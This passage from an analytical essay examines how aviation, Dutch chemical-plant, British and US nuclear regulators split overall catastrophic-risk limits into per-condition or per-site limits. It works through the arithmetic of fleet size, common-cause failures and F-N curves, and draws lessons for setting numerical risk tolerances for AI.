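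A backup system reduces risk much less if its failures are not independent of the first system's. Suppose two systems back each other up, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit. If one in a hundred failures of the first system also disables the second, both fail about once in ten million hours. This one failure condition would use up the allowance for all hundred. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however rare it is.

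The regulators leave some dangers out of their probability calculations because they lack usable statistics. Both exclude certain evacuation equipment because they cannot determine the probabilities of the many situations in which people might have to leave an aircraft, so they require particular design features or reliability tests instead. The FAA also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews or maintenance staff.

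The one-in-a-billion arithmetic doesn't cover software errors, and this is the most relevant exclusion for AI. A model that helps someone build a weapon, or acts against its developer's wishes, is closer to a software error than to a worn-out pump. In the earlier version of the circular, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the FAA explained that nobody could feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remained in a program after testing. Regulators instead handle software through "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, checking and testing that is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm.

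Finally, the regulator sets the same limit for every manufacturer. The FAA has aligned its severity classes and probabilities with EASA's, so a manufacturer cannot get an easier limit by choosing between them. Even so, the FAA treats the numbers as guidelines, and a calculation that puts a failure below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### If there are more than a hundred

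Assuming a hundred catastrophic failure conditions lets a manufacturer assess each one without knowing the results for the others. But meeting every limit doesn't guarantee that the total stays within the original ceiling. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at one in a billion, would meet the numerical guideline for every condition, yet its combined rate would be three in ten million, three times the ceiling.

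Equal shares can also rule out an aircraft that meets the overall ceiling. An aircraft with only ten catastrophic conditions, each at five in a billion, would have a combined rate of one in twenty million, half the ceiling, yet every condition would exceed its own limit. Under the original Concorde standard, a designer could have offset a hazard that was hard to reduce with improvements elsewhere. Equal shares don't allow this unless the regulator makes an exception.

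The FAA also lets a manufacturer treat a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, because such calculations are uncertain, and it may accept higher figures case by case. A hundred conditions at three in a billion would add up to three times the ceiling. Real aircraft may still be under the ceiling, since many conditions may be far below their limits. But the regulators' guidance does not require anyone to count the conditions and compare their total probability with one in ten million.

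This matters more as aircraft become more complicated. When the FAA began assigning probabilities in 1982, its main aim was to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed limit for each condition can't do that alone, because the permitted total grows with the number of conditions. The regulators also didn't divide a total among the conditions in the next severity class down. Each "hazardous" condition, which may kill a small number of people, can occur at a rate of up to about one in ten million per hour. That is as high as the intended limit for all catastrophic conditions combined, and the guidance doesn't assume how many hazardous conditions an aircraft has.

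The approval process has another such gap because the FAA checks each type of aircraft separately, although it wants an "extremely improbable" condition to be one that nobody expects to occur on any airliner the rule covers. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours over its life. A single condition at its limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in those 60 million hours, so one could reasonably expect it never to happen. A hundred such conditions would together be expected to cause six accidents, or sixty across ten types like this one.

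The regulators' best defence is the safety record. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde-era values because service has shown that the safety actually achieved remains acceptable. But it credits the combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numbers, so the record does not show that a hundred failures was a good guess. This defence also works only if accidents are frequent enough to reveal a bad guess and small enough for the industry to survive and correct it. An AI regulator that divided an acceptable level of catastrophic risk by an arbitrary number could not count on discovering a bad guess this way.

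### More flying at the same rate

At a constant rate per flight hour, twice as many hours mean twice as many accidents, even if every aircraft complies with every rule.

Boeing (1997) forecast that air travel would grow by 4.9% a year and that the world's jet fleet would grow from 11,500 aircraft at the end of 1996 to 23,600 in 2016. The table shows the effect of this growth at fixed accident rates, assuming for illustration that each jet flies 2,500 hours a year.

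| What the rate covers | Rate per flight hour | Expected per year, 1996 fleet | Expected per year, 2016 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents in the historical record | 1 in 1 million | 29 | 59 |
| All catastrophic system failures, at the ceiling | 1 in 10 million | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| One failure condition, at its limit | 1 in 1 billion | 0.03 | 0.06 |

To keep the yearly number at its 1996 level, the regulators would have had to halve the rate, and so lower the limit for each failure condition to about one in two billion, but they left the limit unchanged.

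According to Aviation Week's *Airclaims Unconvinced That Hull Losses Will Grow With Traffic*, Boeing, the FAA and others had been predicting that airlines would lose more jets as traffic grew, but Airclaims, an aviation information company, was sceptical. The Flight Safety Foundation had projected in 1992 that accident rates would keep improving over the next fifteen years, but that predictable influences would work against an improvement in the number of accidents.

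The rate was not certain to improve, either. In FlightGlobal's *Hull-loss accident rate climbing*, Boeing's Earl Weener warned that hull losses per million departures were rising and, if the trend continued, would exceed the level of twenty years earlier. Around 2000, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that the accident rate for commercial aircraft had stayed about the same for two decades. American passenger numbers had more than doubled between 1983 and 1999, and the FAA expected them to grow by another 53% by 2010. If the accident rate stayed flat, the number of accidents would grow roughly in step with passenger numbers.

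The next target was also a rate. IATA, the airlines' trade association, marked a goal of 0.65 lost aircraft per million flights on its chart *Western-built Jet Traffic and Hull Loss Rates 1995-2004*, where the labelled yearly rates run from 0.78 to 1.34. Going from the worst of those rates to the goal would halve the losses per flight, which would only offset a doubling of flights. If traffic then doubled again, the number of aircraft lost each year would also double, even if airlines still met the goal.

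One reason to prefer a rate is that it measures what a passenger cares about, the danger of the flight she is taking. Another is that it lets a growing industry carry more people without making any of them less safe. To limit the total number of catastrophes, a society would need either a cap on the activity or a rate that tightens as the activity grows. Aviation's guidance contains neither, and launch regulators likewise limit the risk of each rocket flight but not the number of flights.

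### The figure in AI papers

Writers on AI risk often cite aviation as an example of a numerical limit, but they tend to leave out where the one-in-a-billion figure came from. Campos and colleagues write that the FAA sets the "acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents" at less than one per billion flight hours, which they convert to one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane years. This presents the limit for one failure condition as the limit for all catastrophic accidents. The limit for all system-caused catastrophes together is a hundred times higher, and the historical rate of serious accidents is a thousand times higher.

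A rough check shows that one catastrophe per billion hours can't be a total, since the 1996 fleet in the table would then have only one crash worldwide about every 35 years. The conversion into plane years is correct only if an aircraft is in the air for all 8,760 hours of the year. At 2,500 hours a year, a billion hours is 400,000 plane years.

Koessler and colleagues are more careful, though not entirely clear. They give one in a billion per flight hour as the American limit for "failure conditions" that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. That is close to the regulator's wording, but they don't mention that the limit applies to each condition separately or that it came from dividing a total by a hundred. They also list it alongside British nuclear limits on the risk of death to a member of the public. A reader could easily take all of these as limits on the total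 risk from an activity.

The confusion is understandable, since both papers cite the FAA's 1988 circular, which gives the limit without deriving it and never mentions the hundred failures. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, because the FAA wrote in the circular that "each failure condition" should have a probability that matches its severity. But the circular also describes extremely improbable failure conditions, in the plural, as those with a probability of about one in a billion or less, which someone could read as a limit on all of them together. In the 2024 version that replaced it, the FAA wrote that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

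The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of a hundred failures in only two sentences, then notes that EASA plans to apply the same one-in-a-billion limit to some electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities.

The mistake matters to anyone who wants to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to AI, though it doesn't weaken the main point Campos and colleagues draw from aviation, that regulators rather than companies should set the tolerance. A regulator who took one in a billion as society's total for AI and split it among the 120 permissions in the forty-model example would be dividing a figure that others had already divided by a hundred. A regulator who allowed each permission one in a billion without counting the permissions would repeat aviation's shortcut, with no accident record to check it against.

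## The Netherlands: a national limit turned into a limit for each plant

Dutch engineers set a risk limit for the whole country, then used a formula to work out how strict the rule for one chemical plant has to be, given the number of plants. Aviation regulators, by contrast, divided their total by a hundred because that was a convenient guess. Han Vrijling of Delft University of Technology and his colleagues published the Dutch method in the 1990s, building on work by the committee that advised the Dutch government on flood defences. The main papers are *A framework for risk evaluation* by Houben, Vrijling and van Hengel (1995) and *Acceptable risk as a basis for design* by Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben (1998). In the 1998 paper, they call the degree of protection a matter of political choice.

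The Netherlands started with a national limit because local developments can add up to something that society as a whole finds unacceptable. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, illustrates this with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, the fault kills someone about once a century. If it sells 10 million, the fault kills about 100 people a year, though no driver is in more danger.

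### The national limit

The method caps the expected number of deaths a year plus a margin for bad years:

$$E + k\sigma \le 100\,\beta$$

*E* is the expected number of people an activity kills nationwide in a year. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how much yearly deaths vary around that average. The multiplier *k* sets how much weight the standard deviation gets, and the engineers proposed a value of 3. The policy factor *β* is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from.

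The textbook lists a *β* of 100 for mountain climbing, 10 for riding a motorcycle, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for living with flood risk, and 0.01 for living near a factory or a filling station that sells liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). A *β* of 1 corresponds to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk young men face in traffic.

These values come from accident statistics, on the theory that the risks people already live with show what they accept. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a Delft doctoral thesis, points out that this treats what is as what ought to be, though he finds it useful for spotting outliers. He also doubts that voluntariness is the right measure. A poor man who must drive an old, unsafe car to work tolerates the danger because he has no alternative.

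The standard deviation matters most for rare disasters. The textbook compares a system with a 1 in 100 chance a year of killing one person to a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the small accident and 1 for the large one. With *k* = 3, the small accident scores 0.31 and the large one 3.01. The textbook's variance formula has *N* where it should have *N*², so its figures differ from these.

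For common accidents, the average makes up most of the total. If the 10 million cars fail independently and each failure kills one person, *E* is 100 and *σ* is 10, so the total is 130. That exceeds the limit of 100 for driving, whereas the total for the 1,000 cars is only 0.31.

### From the country to the plant

Suppose the country has *n* plants, each with a yearly chance *p* of an accident that kills *N* people. The expected number of deaths per year is *npN*. The variance for one plant is *p*(1 − *p*)*N*², or about *pN*² when *p* is tiny. If the plants fail independently, their variances add, so the national standard deviation is about *N*√(*np*).

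For rare accidents *np* is far below 1, and its square root is much larger than *np* itself. The standard deviation then swamps the expected toll, so the engineers can drop *E* from the limit. This leaves *kN*√(*np*) ≤ 100*β*, and solving for *p* gives the rule for one plant:

$$p \le \frac{C}{N^2}, \qquad C = \left(\frac{100\,\beta}{k\sqrt{n}}\right)^2$$

This limit is a straight line on an F-N curve, which plots how often accidents kill *N* or more people on logarithmic axes. With *β* = 0.03, *k* = 3 and *n* = 1,000, the numerator is 3 and the denominator about 95, and squaring their ratio gives a *C* of 0.001. Accidents at each plant may then kill 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. With 4,000 plants, *C* falls to 0.00025, so the frequency allowed for each plant is four times lower.

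The table follows an accident that kills exactly 100 people and assumes that every plant sits on its limit.

| Plants | *C* | One plant | All plants together | *E* + 3*σ* (limit: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 3.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.00025 | 1 in 40 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 3.01 |
| 4,000, line left alone | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 2,500 a year | 6.04 |

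The figure is slightly above 3 because the shortcut drops *E*. It rises as accidents get smaller, to 3.1 for accidents that kill ten people and 4 for those that kill one, so the shortcut works better for disasters than for ordinary fatal accidents.

Multiplying *C* by the number of plants gives (100*β*/*k*)², which is 1 with these values, however many plants there are. The country as a whole therefore has a limit of 1/*N*² a year, shared equally among the plants, so each new plant reduces the share of the others. Going from 1,000 plants to 4,000 would oblige existing operators to cut their accident frequencies by three quarters, even though their plants had not changed. A regulator could avoid this by holding back part of the total for new plants, but the formula has no term for a reserve.

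The square of *N* expresses aversion to large accidents. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, although ten times rarer would keep the expected deaths equal. In this method the square comes from limiting the standard deviation, because variance grows with the square of the death toll. If the engineers had set *k* to zero and limited only expected deaths, the rule for 1,000 plants would have been 0.003/*N*. That rule would allow accidents that kill 100 people to happen 300 times as often at each plant as the Dutch line does.

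The textbook notes that converting the national limit into a plant limit depends on the probability distribution of the death toll. The derivation above assumes each plant has one possible accident of one size, but a real plant might have a small leak, a large fire or a toxic cloud. If each of the 1,000 plants had an F-N curve that ran exactly along the line for every toll from 1 to 1,000 deaths, every plant would comply, but the national figure would be about 12.6, four times the limit. Checking the national limit would therefore still require adding up the risks from all the plants.

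### Accidents that happen together

If either all 1,000 plants or none failed in any given year, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but the standard deviation would be about 32 times larger than if they failed independently. For plants on the 0.001/*N*² line, the national figure would be about 95, compared with a limit of 3. Meeting that limit would require a line a thousand times stricter for each plant, at 0.000001/*N*². Dependence between plants therefore makes the Dutch limit harder to meet, although it would make a limit on the chance of at least one accident easier to meet.

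Independence is a reasonable assumption for chemical plants in different towns, which rarely explode together. It is a much weaker assumption for floods, because one storm surge can overwhelm several "dike rings", areas that dikes or high ground protect from flooding. The textbook applies the same formula to about 100 dike rings and treats them as independent, which gives *C* = 0.11 with *β* = 0.1. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of Dutch flood safety, found that simultaneous flooding of several dike rings has a significant effect on the national level of risk.

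The study's first estimate of the national curve added up the curves of the separate dike rings, which assumes that no two flood at once. For example, if two dike rings each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a flood that kills 600 people, adding their curves gives an average of two such floods every 1,000 years and none that kills 1,000. If the same storm always floods both, there is an average of one flood every 1,000 years, and it kills 1,200.

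Even assuming independence, the formula sets a strict limit on floods. For a dike ring where a flood would kill 1,000 people, it allows one flood in about nine million years. *Multi layer safety* (Vrijling, 2014) reports that a government committee in 1960 weighed the cost of higher dikes against economic damage alone and arrived at an acceptable flood probability of about 1 in 125,000 a year for Central Holland.

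### How the authorities used the line

The line that Dutch authorities apply to hazardous plants is 0.001/*N*² a year, exactly what the formula gives for 1,000 plants. Despite this match, the line's history suggests that it did not come from carefully dividing a national tolerance. According to the flood study, the government first developed the line for LPG filling stations and later applied it to all plants covered by the EU's Seveso rules on major accidents. If one national limit was meant to cover all these sites, extending the line without lowering it increased the total permitted risk.

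The value *β* = 0.03 also looks as if it was chosen to fit an existing line. The textbook's value for a factory is 0.01, which gives the separate Dutch limit of 1 in a million a year on one person's risk. Using 0.01 for the societal line would make it nine times stricter, because *C* depends on the square of *β*. The textbook says only that the Dutch requirement "corresponds" to these values. Different parts of the government also had their own approaches. *What is acceptable risk?* (Wessels and van Hengel, 1993) compared the flood committee's approach with that of the housing and environment ministry.

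Since a 2004 decree, authorities must refuse a permit if houses or schools would fall inside the zone where a person's yearly risk exceeds 1 in a million, but they use the societal line only as a reference. According to the textbook, they must justify exceeding that line and must also explain why a risk below it is acceptable. Vrijling describes the practice a little more loosely, saying that authorities grant permission in principle if a plant meets the individual limit and its curve lies below an "advisory line".

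Engineers can disagree about where the danger zone around a plant ends, and their risk estimates can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the model and their judgement. The government therefore prescribed a single model for everyone. This makes plants comparable and licensing more predictable, but loses site-specific detail. If the shared model underestimates some kind of accident, it does so at every plant, so the errors do not cancel when someone adds up the plants' risks to get a national total.

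As the textbook and the flood study describe the policy, it has no step for adding up the risks of all the plants and comparing the total with a national limit. The flood study did add up the risks of dike rings to inform new standards, but its results were preliminary. Vrijling proposed combining the F-N curves of all the plants in a region, but only to decide how many rescue workers the region should employ.

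Jongejan came closest to comparing a national total with an official limit. He took a national F-N curve for road transport of hazardous materials, based on data from the Dutch public health institute, and drew the lowest line with the Dutch slope that stays above it, which was 1.5/*N*² a year. The official limit for transport is 0.01/*N*² a year for each kilometre of route. At that limit, 150 kilometres of road would together reach the line he drew for the whole country. The national road network is far longer, so the limit for each kilometre hardly constrains the total.

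### What critics object to

The transport rule can also reject the safer of two routes. Jongejan compares two routes of 25 kilometres each. On the first, every kilometre just meets the limit, so the route's total risk is 0.25/*N*² a year. On the second, one kilometre exceeds the limit fivefold and the rest carry little risk, so the total is not much above 0.05/*N*². An official who checks each kilometre approves the first route and rejects the second, even though the second has about a fifth of the risk.

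An operator can exploit the same weakness by dividing a plant between two companies. If the plant's curve is at 0.002/*N*², twice the line, two companies with half the risk each are on the line, but the people living nearby are no safer. Recounting the plants barely tightens the limit, since *n* rises only from 1,000 to 1,001. *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996) raised this possibility, Jongejan reports, so one of the method's inventors knew about it. Dutch rules at first prevented this indirectly, because each new company counted as a neighbour of the other, and one would almost certainly have had to close to meet the limit on individual risk. The 2004 decree dropped this protection.

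F-N limits also have a deeper problem of consistency, which Jongejan illustrates with two accidents. One kills 10 people with a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and the other kills 100 people with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose an official finds this pair just tolerable and draws a limit through the resulting F-N curve. Engineers then eliminate the larger accident. If the official considers a death toll ten times higher to be a hundred times worse, she should now accept the smaller accident at 2 in 100, but her limit allows only 1.01 in 100. Jongejan shows that the limit stays right only if she regards all fatal accidents as equally bad, whatever their size, which hardly anyone does. He still thinks such limits can be practical tools for roughly balancing safety against other interests, which seems fair, provided nobody treats a small breach as proof that a risk is wrong to take.

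His main objection is to equal shares, because some plants can cut their risk cheaply and others only at great expense. To reach a given national total at the lowest cost, regulators should demand more from the plants that can cut risk cheaply. He argues that regulators who set the same line for every plant confuse efficiency with fairness, since the individual limit already protects each neighbour from too large a share of the danger.

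Working out what safety costs at each site would be complicated, so he suggests that regulators instead give each plant or route a share of the national total in proportion to the hazardous material it handles. They would first divide each quantity by the legal threshold for that substance, so one tonne of chlorine would count as much as eight tonnes of LPG. In his made-up network of six roads, the busiest carries 36% of the adjusted quantity, so its limit line is 0.36 × 1.5/*N*², or 0.54/*N*². The quietest road's limit is about a tenth of that.

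Jongejan admits that this lacks scientific rigour and offers it mainly to provoke debate. Unlike under the equal-shares formula, an operator gains nothing by splitting a plant in two, because the two halves together handle the same quantity. But operators get a larger allowance for handling more dangerous material, so a company that found a way to use less chlorine would lose part of its share.

Other critics doubt that counting deaths is enough. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) argued for judging each risk according to its nature, because "not all risk problems are equal". The Swiss criterion partly does this by also covering injuries, polluted water and soil, and damage to property.

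### Britain and other countries

HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, which is 500 times looser than the Dutch limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year for one plant. British operators must still reduce the risk below their limit where practicable, so the two limits are used somewhat differently, but that hardly explains a factor of 500.

For transport, the comparison depends on distance, because HSE's limit covers a whole pipeline or railway line. The Dutch limit allows one accident killing 50 or more people every 250,000 years on each kilometre. A 50-kilometre route at that limit reaches 1 in 5,000 a year, the same as HSE's limit, and a 100-kilometre route is allowed twice as much.

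Britain's criterion has no term for the number of sites, and HSE did not derive it from a national limit. Kevin O'Donnell, who worked on HSE's response to a 2007 public consultation on societal risk, found that about 50 of some 1,400 British major-hazard sites exceeded the criterion. Together, those 50 sites would be expected to cause an accident of the size it covers more than once a century. If all 1,400 were exactly at the limit, the country could expect one every three or four years. A thousand Dutch plants exactly at the Dutch limit would be expected to cause one every 2,500 years.

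The number of plants could explain some of the differences between countries. Under the Dutch formula, two countries with the same national tolerance would set different lines if one had four times as many plants as the other. But Britain's total of 1,400 sites is close to the 1,000 in the Dutch calculation, so the British limit permits a much larger national total than the Dutch one.

The Dutch line limits the probability of a 1,000-death accident to one in a billion a year. That is well inside the range in the survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, where the loosest limit is 100,000 times the strictest. Duijm (2009), in a report for the Danish environmental agency, describes more agreement in Europe, with practice converging on the Dutch line of 1 in 1,000 a year for one death, falling a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. HSE's figure does not fit this line. Jongejan notes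 that the slopes of such lines typically range from 1, which treats all expected deaths alike, to 2, the Dutch slope.

The Netherlands has not treated large accidents consistently. Its limit line for plants gives extra weight to deaths in large accidents, while the cost-benefit calculations behind its flood defences gave each death the same weight regardless of how many people died in the same flood.

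Germany, and France before a chemical explosion in Toulouse, decided where plants could go by considering what a reference accident would do to the surroundings, without using probabilities. Capability thresholds for AI resemble this approach, since a developer mostly judges what a model could help someone do and seldom estimates how often that would happen. Regulators who work this way can still require plants to be very safe, but they have no accident frequencies to add up.

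## Nuclear power: a limit per reactor and the risk of the whole fleet

Engineers estimate how often each American nuclear reactor's core might overheat and suffer severe damage, so regulators have accident frequencies they could add up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares each estimate with a benchmark for a single reactor, but it has no benchmark for all the country's reactors together. Its staff and advisers have argued for more than twenty years about the narrower question of whether reactors on one site should share one limit.

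### The 1986 safety goals

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) state its safety objectives more clearly. According to Hossein Nourbakhsh's 2025 NRC history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the NRC adopted a policy statement in 1986 with two qualitative goals. The first is that nobody should bear a significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

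The Commission attached two numbers to these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

In 2020, the NRC endorsed guidance for new designs that translates these into annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for death from cancer.

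Both numbers limit the risk to individual neighbours. This is true even of the cancer objective, which mentions "the population". The NRC's independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, pointed out in 1985 that this objective takes no account of how many people live nearby. A reactor in Texas adds practically nothing to the risk of someone who lives beside a reactor in Illinois, so a country could build any number of well-separated plants without breaching either objective.

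The goal for society sets no numerical limit, though earlier proposals did. In 1980 the committee suggested that accidents and emissions should cause no more than ten delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two, for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a large reactor's yearly output. Pollution from a coal plant producing the same amount of electricity would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. Like aviation's rate per flight hour, such a limit would have let total deaths grow with output.

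The Commission excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from the 1983 version of the goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The risk of AI misuse is similarly hard to measure, since its frequency depends on what malicious people decide to do. The objectives also don't cover land contamination, a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident. In 2000 the staff considered a goal for it but advised against one because their models could not predict such effects well enough.

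### Two working limits

To check a health objective directly, an engineer has to model an accident from the first failure through the release, the weather and the evacuation to the resulting deaths. Regulators therefore set limits on two earlier events that are easier to estimate. The limit for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The limit for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before the people nearby can leave, is 1 in 100,000. According to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, the core-damage limit stands in for the cancer objective and the release limit for the prompt-death objective.

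The substitution depends on how likely each event is to kill someone living nearby. If a large early release occurs once in 100,000 years, a neighbour's yearly risk of dying from it stays below 1 in 2 million as long as the release gives that person less than a 1 in 20 chance of dying. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 years, the chance that it gives a neighbour a fatal cancer must stay below 1 in 50 to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 500,000.

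Neither working limit is in the policy statement. The Commission included the core-damage figure in its drafts of 1982 and 1983 and dropped it in 1986. In 1990 it called the figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", but said that such subdivided objectives should not become requirements. The staff proposed the release limit in 1997, working backwards from existing risk studies to a value that would meet the prompt-death objective. They later asked to add both limits to the policy, but the Commission declined in 2001 and has not changed the text since 1986. A reactor above the limits can keep operating, although regulators expect its owner to propose only changes that do not increase its risk.

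The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also older than the health objectives, and some early supporters justified it by the risk of the whole fleet. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed it so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades across the expected fleet. That interval implies a fleet of two or three hundred reactors, but the United States never ran many more than a hundred.

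General Atomic, a reactor designer, also started from the whole programme. Its engineers reasoned that an accident with a frequency of 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) was 99% certain never to happen. This implies about 10,000 reactor-years over the life of the American programme. A regulator could instead choose an acceptable chance of ever having an accident and divide it by the expected number of reactor-years to get a limit per reactor-year. The larger the programme, the stricter this limit would be.

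The Commission came close to setting an aim for the whole fleet in 1986, when it wrote that its regulation should give reasonable assurance against any severe core damage at an American reactor. But if a hundred reactors each run for forty years with exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage a year, the chance of at least one such accident is 33%.

In 1986 the Commission also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years per reactor. The staff spent years trying to define the term, but gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve. The Advisory Committee had warned that a lower-level limit should not be so strict that it accidentally became a new policy.

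### From one reactor to 440

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each one were exactly at the core-damage limit, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 440 × 0.0001 = 0.044 a year, or about one every 23 years. The table shows how the interval changes with the size of the fleet and the strictness of the limit.

| Reactors | Limit for each, per year | One core-damage accident every |
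|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
| 440 | 1 in 10,000 | 23 years |
| 1,320 (today's number tripled) | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |
| 440 | 1 in 100,000 | 227 years |

Power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, two core-damage accidents would be expected in that time, and the usual list has three: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three accidents do not show that reactors exceed the limit, since three or more would occur about a third of the time if the true average were two. But they are also compatible with any rate from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year.

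The count is open to dispute. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the record includes five damaged reactors but only three accidents. Older and smaller reactors also partially melted, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and reactors at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that the NRC never licensed. American reactors have had one large accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. Operators also changed equipment and training after each disaster, so an average over sixty years may overstate the danger of a reactor running today.

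After Fukushima, people asked why regulators needed calculated risks when they had a record of real accidents. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) answered such questions for the NRC and described the calculations as fundamentally based on models of how a plant's systems work. These models can estimate the risk of a particular plant, which can't be done from a handful of accidents elsewhere. But they miss failures that nobody has thought of. In its 1990 study of five American plants, the NRC advised caution about core-damage estimates below 1 in 100,000 a year, partly for this reason. By then, plant operation had revealed failures that analysts had barely recognised in the 1970s, including some that affected several systems at once.

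### One reactor or one site

The Commission used both "plant" and "site" in its 1986 policy, and NRC staff usually took "plant" to mean one reactor. The staff had considered this reasonable because no American site had more than three reactors and their risk seemed low. In *Second Status Paper on the Staff's Proposed Regulatory Structure* (Reyes, 2005), the agency's executive director reported on a plan to treat small modular reactors differently, since developers want to install several on one site to generate as much electricity as one large reactor.

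Fleming (2011), in *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*, found this reasonable but unconvincing. He argued that the health objectives should cover the whole site, including any reactors added later, because people nearby face the danger from everything on it. The Advisory Committee had reached the same conclusion about the health objectives in 2004.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could not agree on how to apply a core damage limit to a plant with several reactors. Its *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005) discusses a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for new designs, using the example of a proposed plant made of eight small modules. Some members wanted the limit to cover all eight together, which with equal shares would allow each module 1 in 800,000. Others wanted to allow each module 1 in 100,000, so the plant as a whole could reach 1 in 12,500. They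 argued that a small module may contain too little radioactive material to cause a large release. Both positions are reasonable, because a limit on how often cores are damaged does not depend on their size.

The committee also disagreed about adding reactors to existing sites. NRC staff had proposed that only the combined risk from a site's new reactors should have to meet the health objectives, regardless of the risk from its old ones. The committee replied that regulators should not approve a new reactor on a site that already exceeded the objectives, but should take no action against such a site if nobody wanted to build there. Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, objected that this would allow any number of old reactors on a site but not the addition of a safer new one. They also noted that old reactors eventually close. A regulator dividing a total risk limit among AI developers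 would face the same problem if existing companies had already used it up.

The committee estimated that all American plants together would cause about one early death and 90 delayed deaths a year. This was small compared with the country's roughly 100,000 accidental deaths and 500,000 cancer deaths. But the committee still thought numerical limits on society's risk were worth considering, because the likely cost to society from accidents at many existing sites probably exceeded what a reasonable limit would allow.

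### When a tenth of the risk is shared

The beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in the 1970s, is the simplest way to calculate how often reactors on the same site would fail together. Suppose each of two reactors has a yearly probability *p* of core damage. The model divides *p* into a part caused by something that strikes both, *βp*, and a part that arises separately in each reactor, (1 − *β*)*p*. Both reactors are damaged if the shared cause occurs, or if their separate causes happen to occur in the same year:

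$$P(\text{both}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If *p* = 1 in 10,000 and *β* = 0.1, the shared part is 1 in 100,000. The separate part is 0.00009 squared, or about 1 in 120 million, which is negligible. The chance that both reactors are damaged is therefore about a tenth of *p*, or a thousand times the *p*² that independence would give.

| Shared fraction *β* | Both damaged in a year | At least one damaged in a year |
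|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The shared fraction also limits what better engineering of each reactor can achieve. If engineers made the separate failures ten times rarer, each reactor's risk would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 53,000, but the chance of losing both would stay at 1 in 100,000. With four identical reactors, the model also gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all four.

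The model behind that last result is crude because it assumes that any shared cause disables everything. In 1983, analysts studying the planned two-reactor Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had to correct for this. Each reactor was to have two emergency diesel generators. The analysts judged that only one of the eight relevant common-cause failures in their data would have disabled all four generators, while the other seven would have affected one reactor's pair.

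Even after this correction, the Seabrook results surprised them. The reactors had separate safety systems and shared little besides the grid connection and the tunnels that supplied cooling water. Fleming reports an estimated core-damage frequency of 23 in 100,000 a year for each reactor, and 3.2 in 100,000 a year for accidents that damage both cores. The second figure is 14% of the first and about 600 times what it would be if the reactors failed independently. Earthquakes accounted for most of the estimated risk to both reactors. Fleming warns that the analysts may have overstated the earthquake risk by assuming that identical components in both reactors would always fail together. The owners cancelled the second reactor, so a two-reactor accident could not happen at Seabrook.

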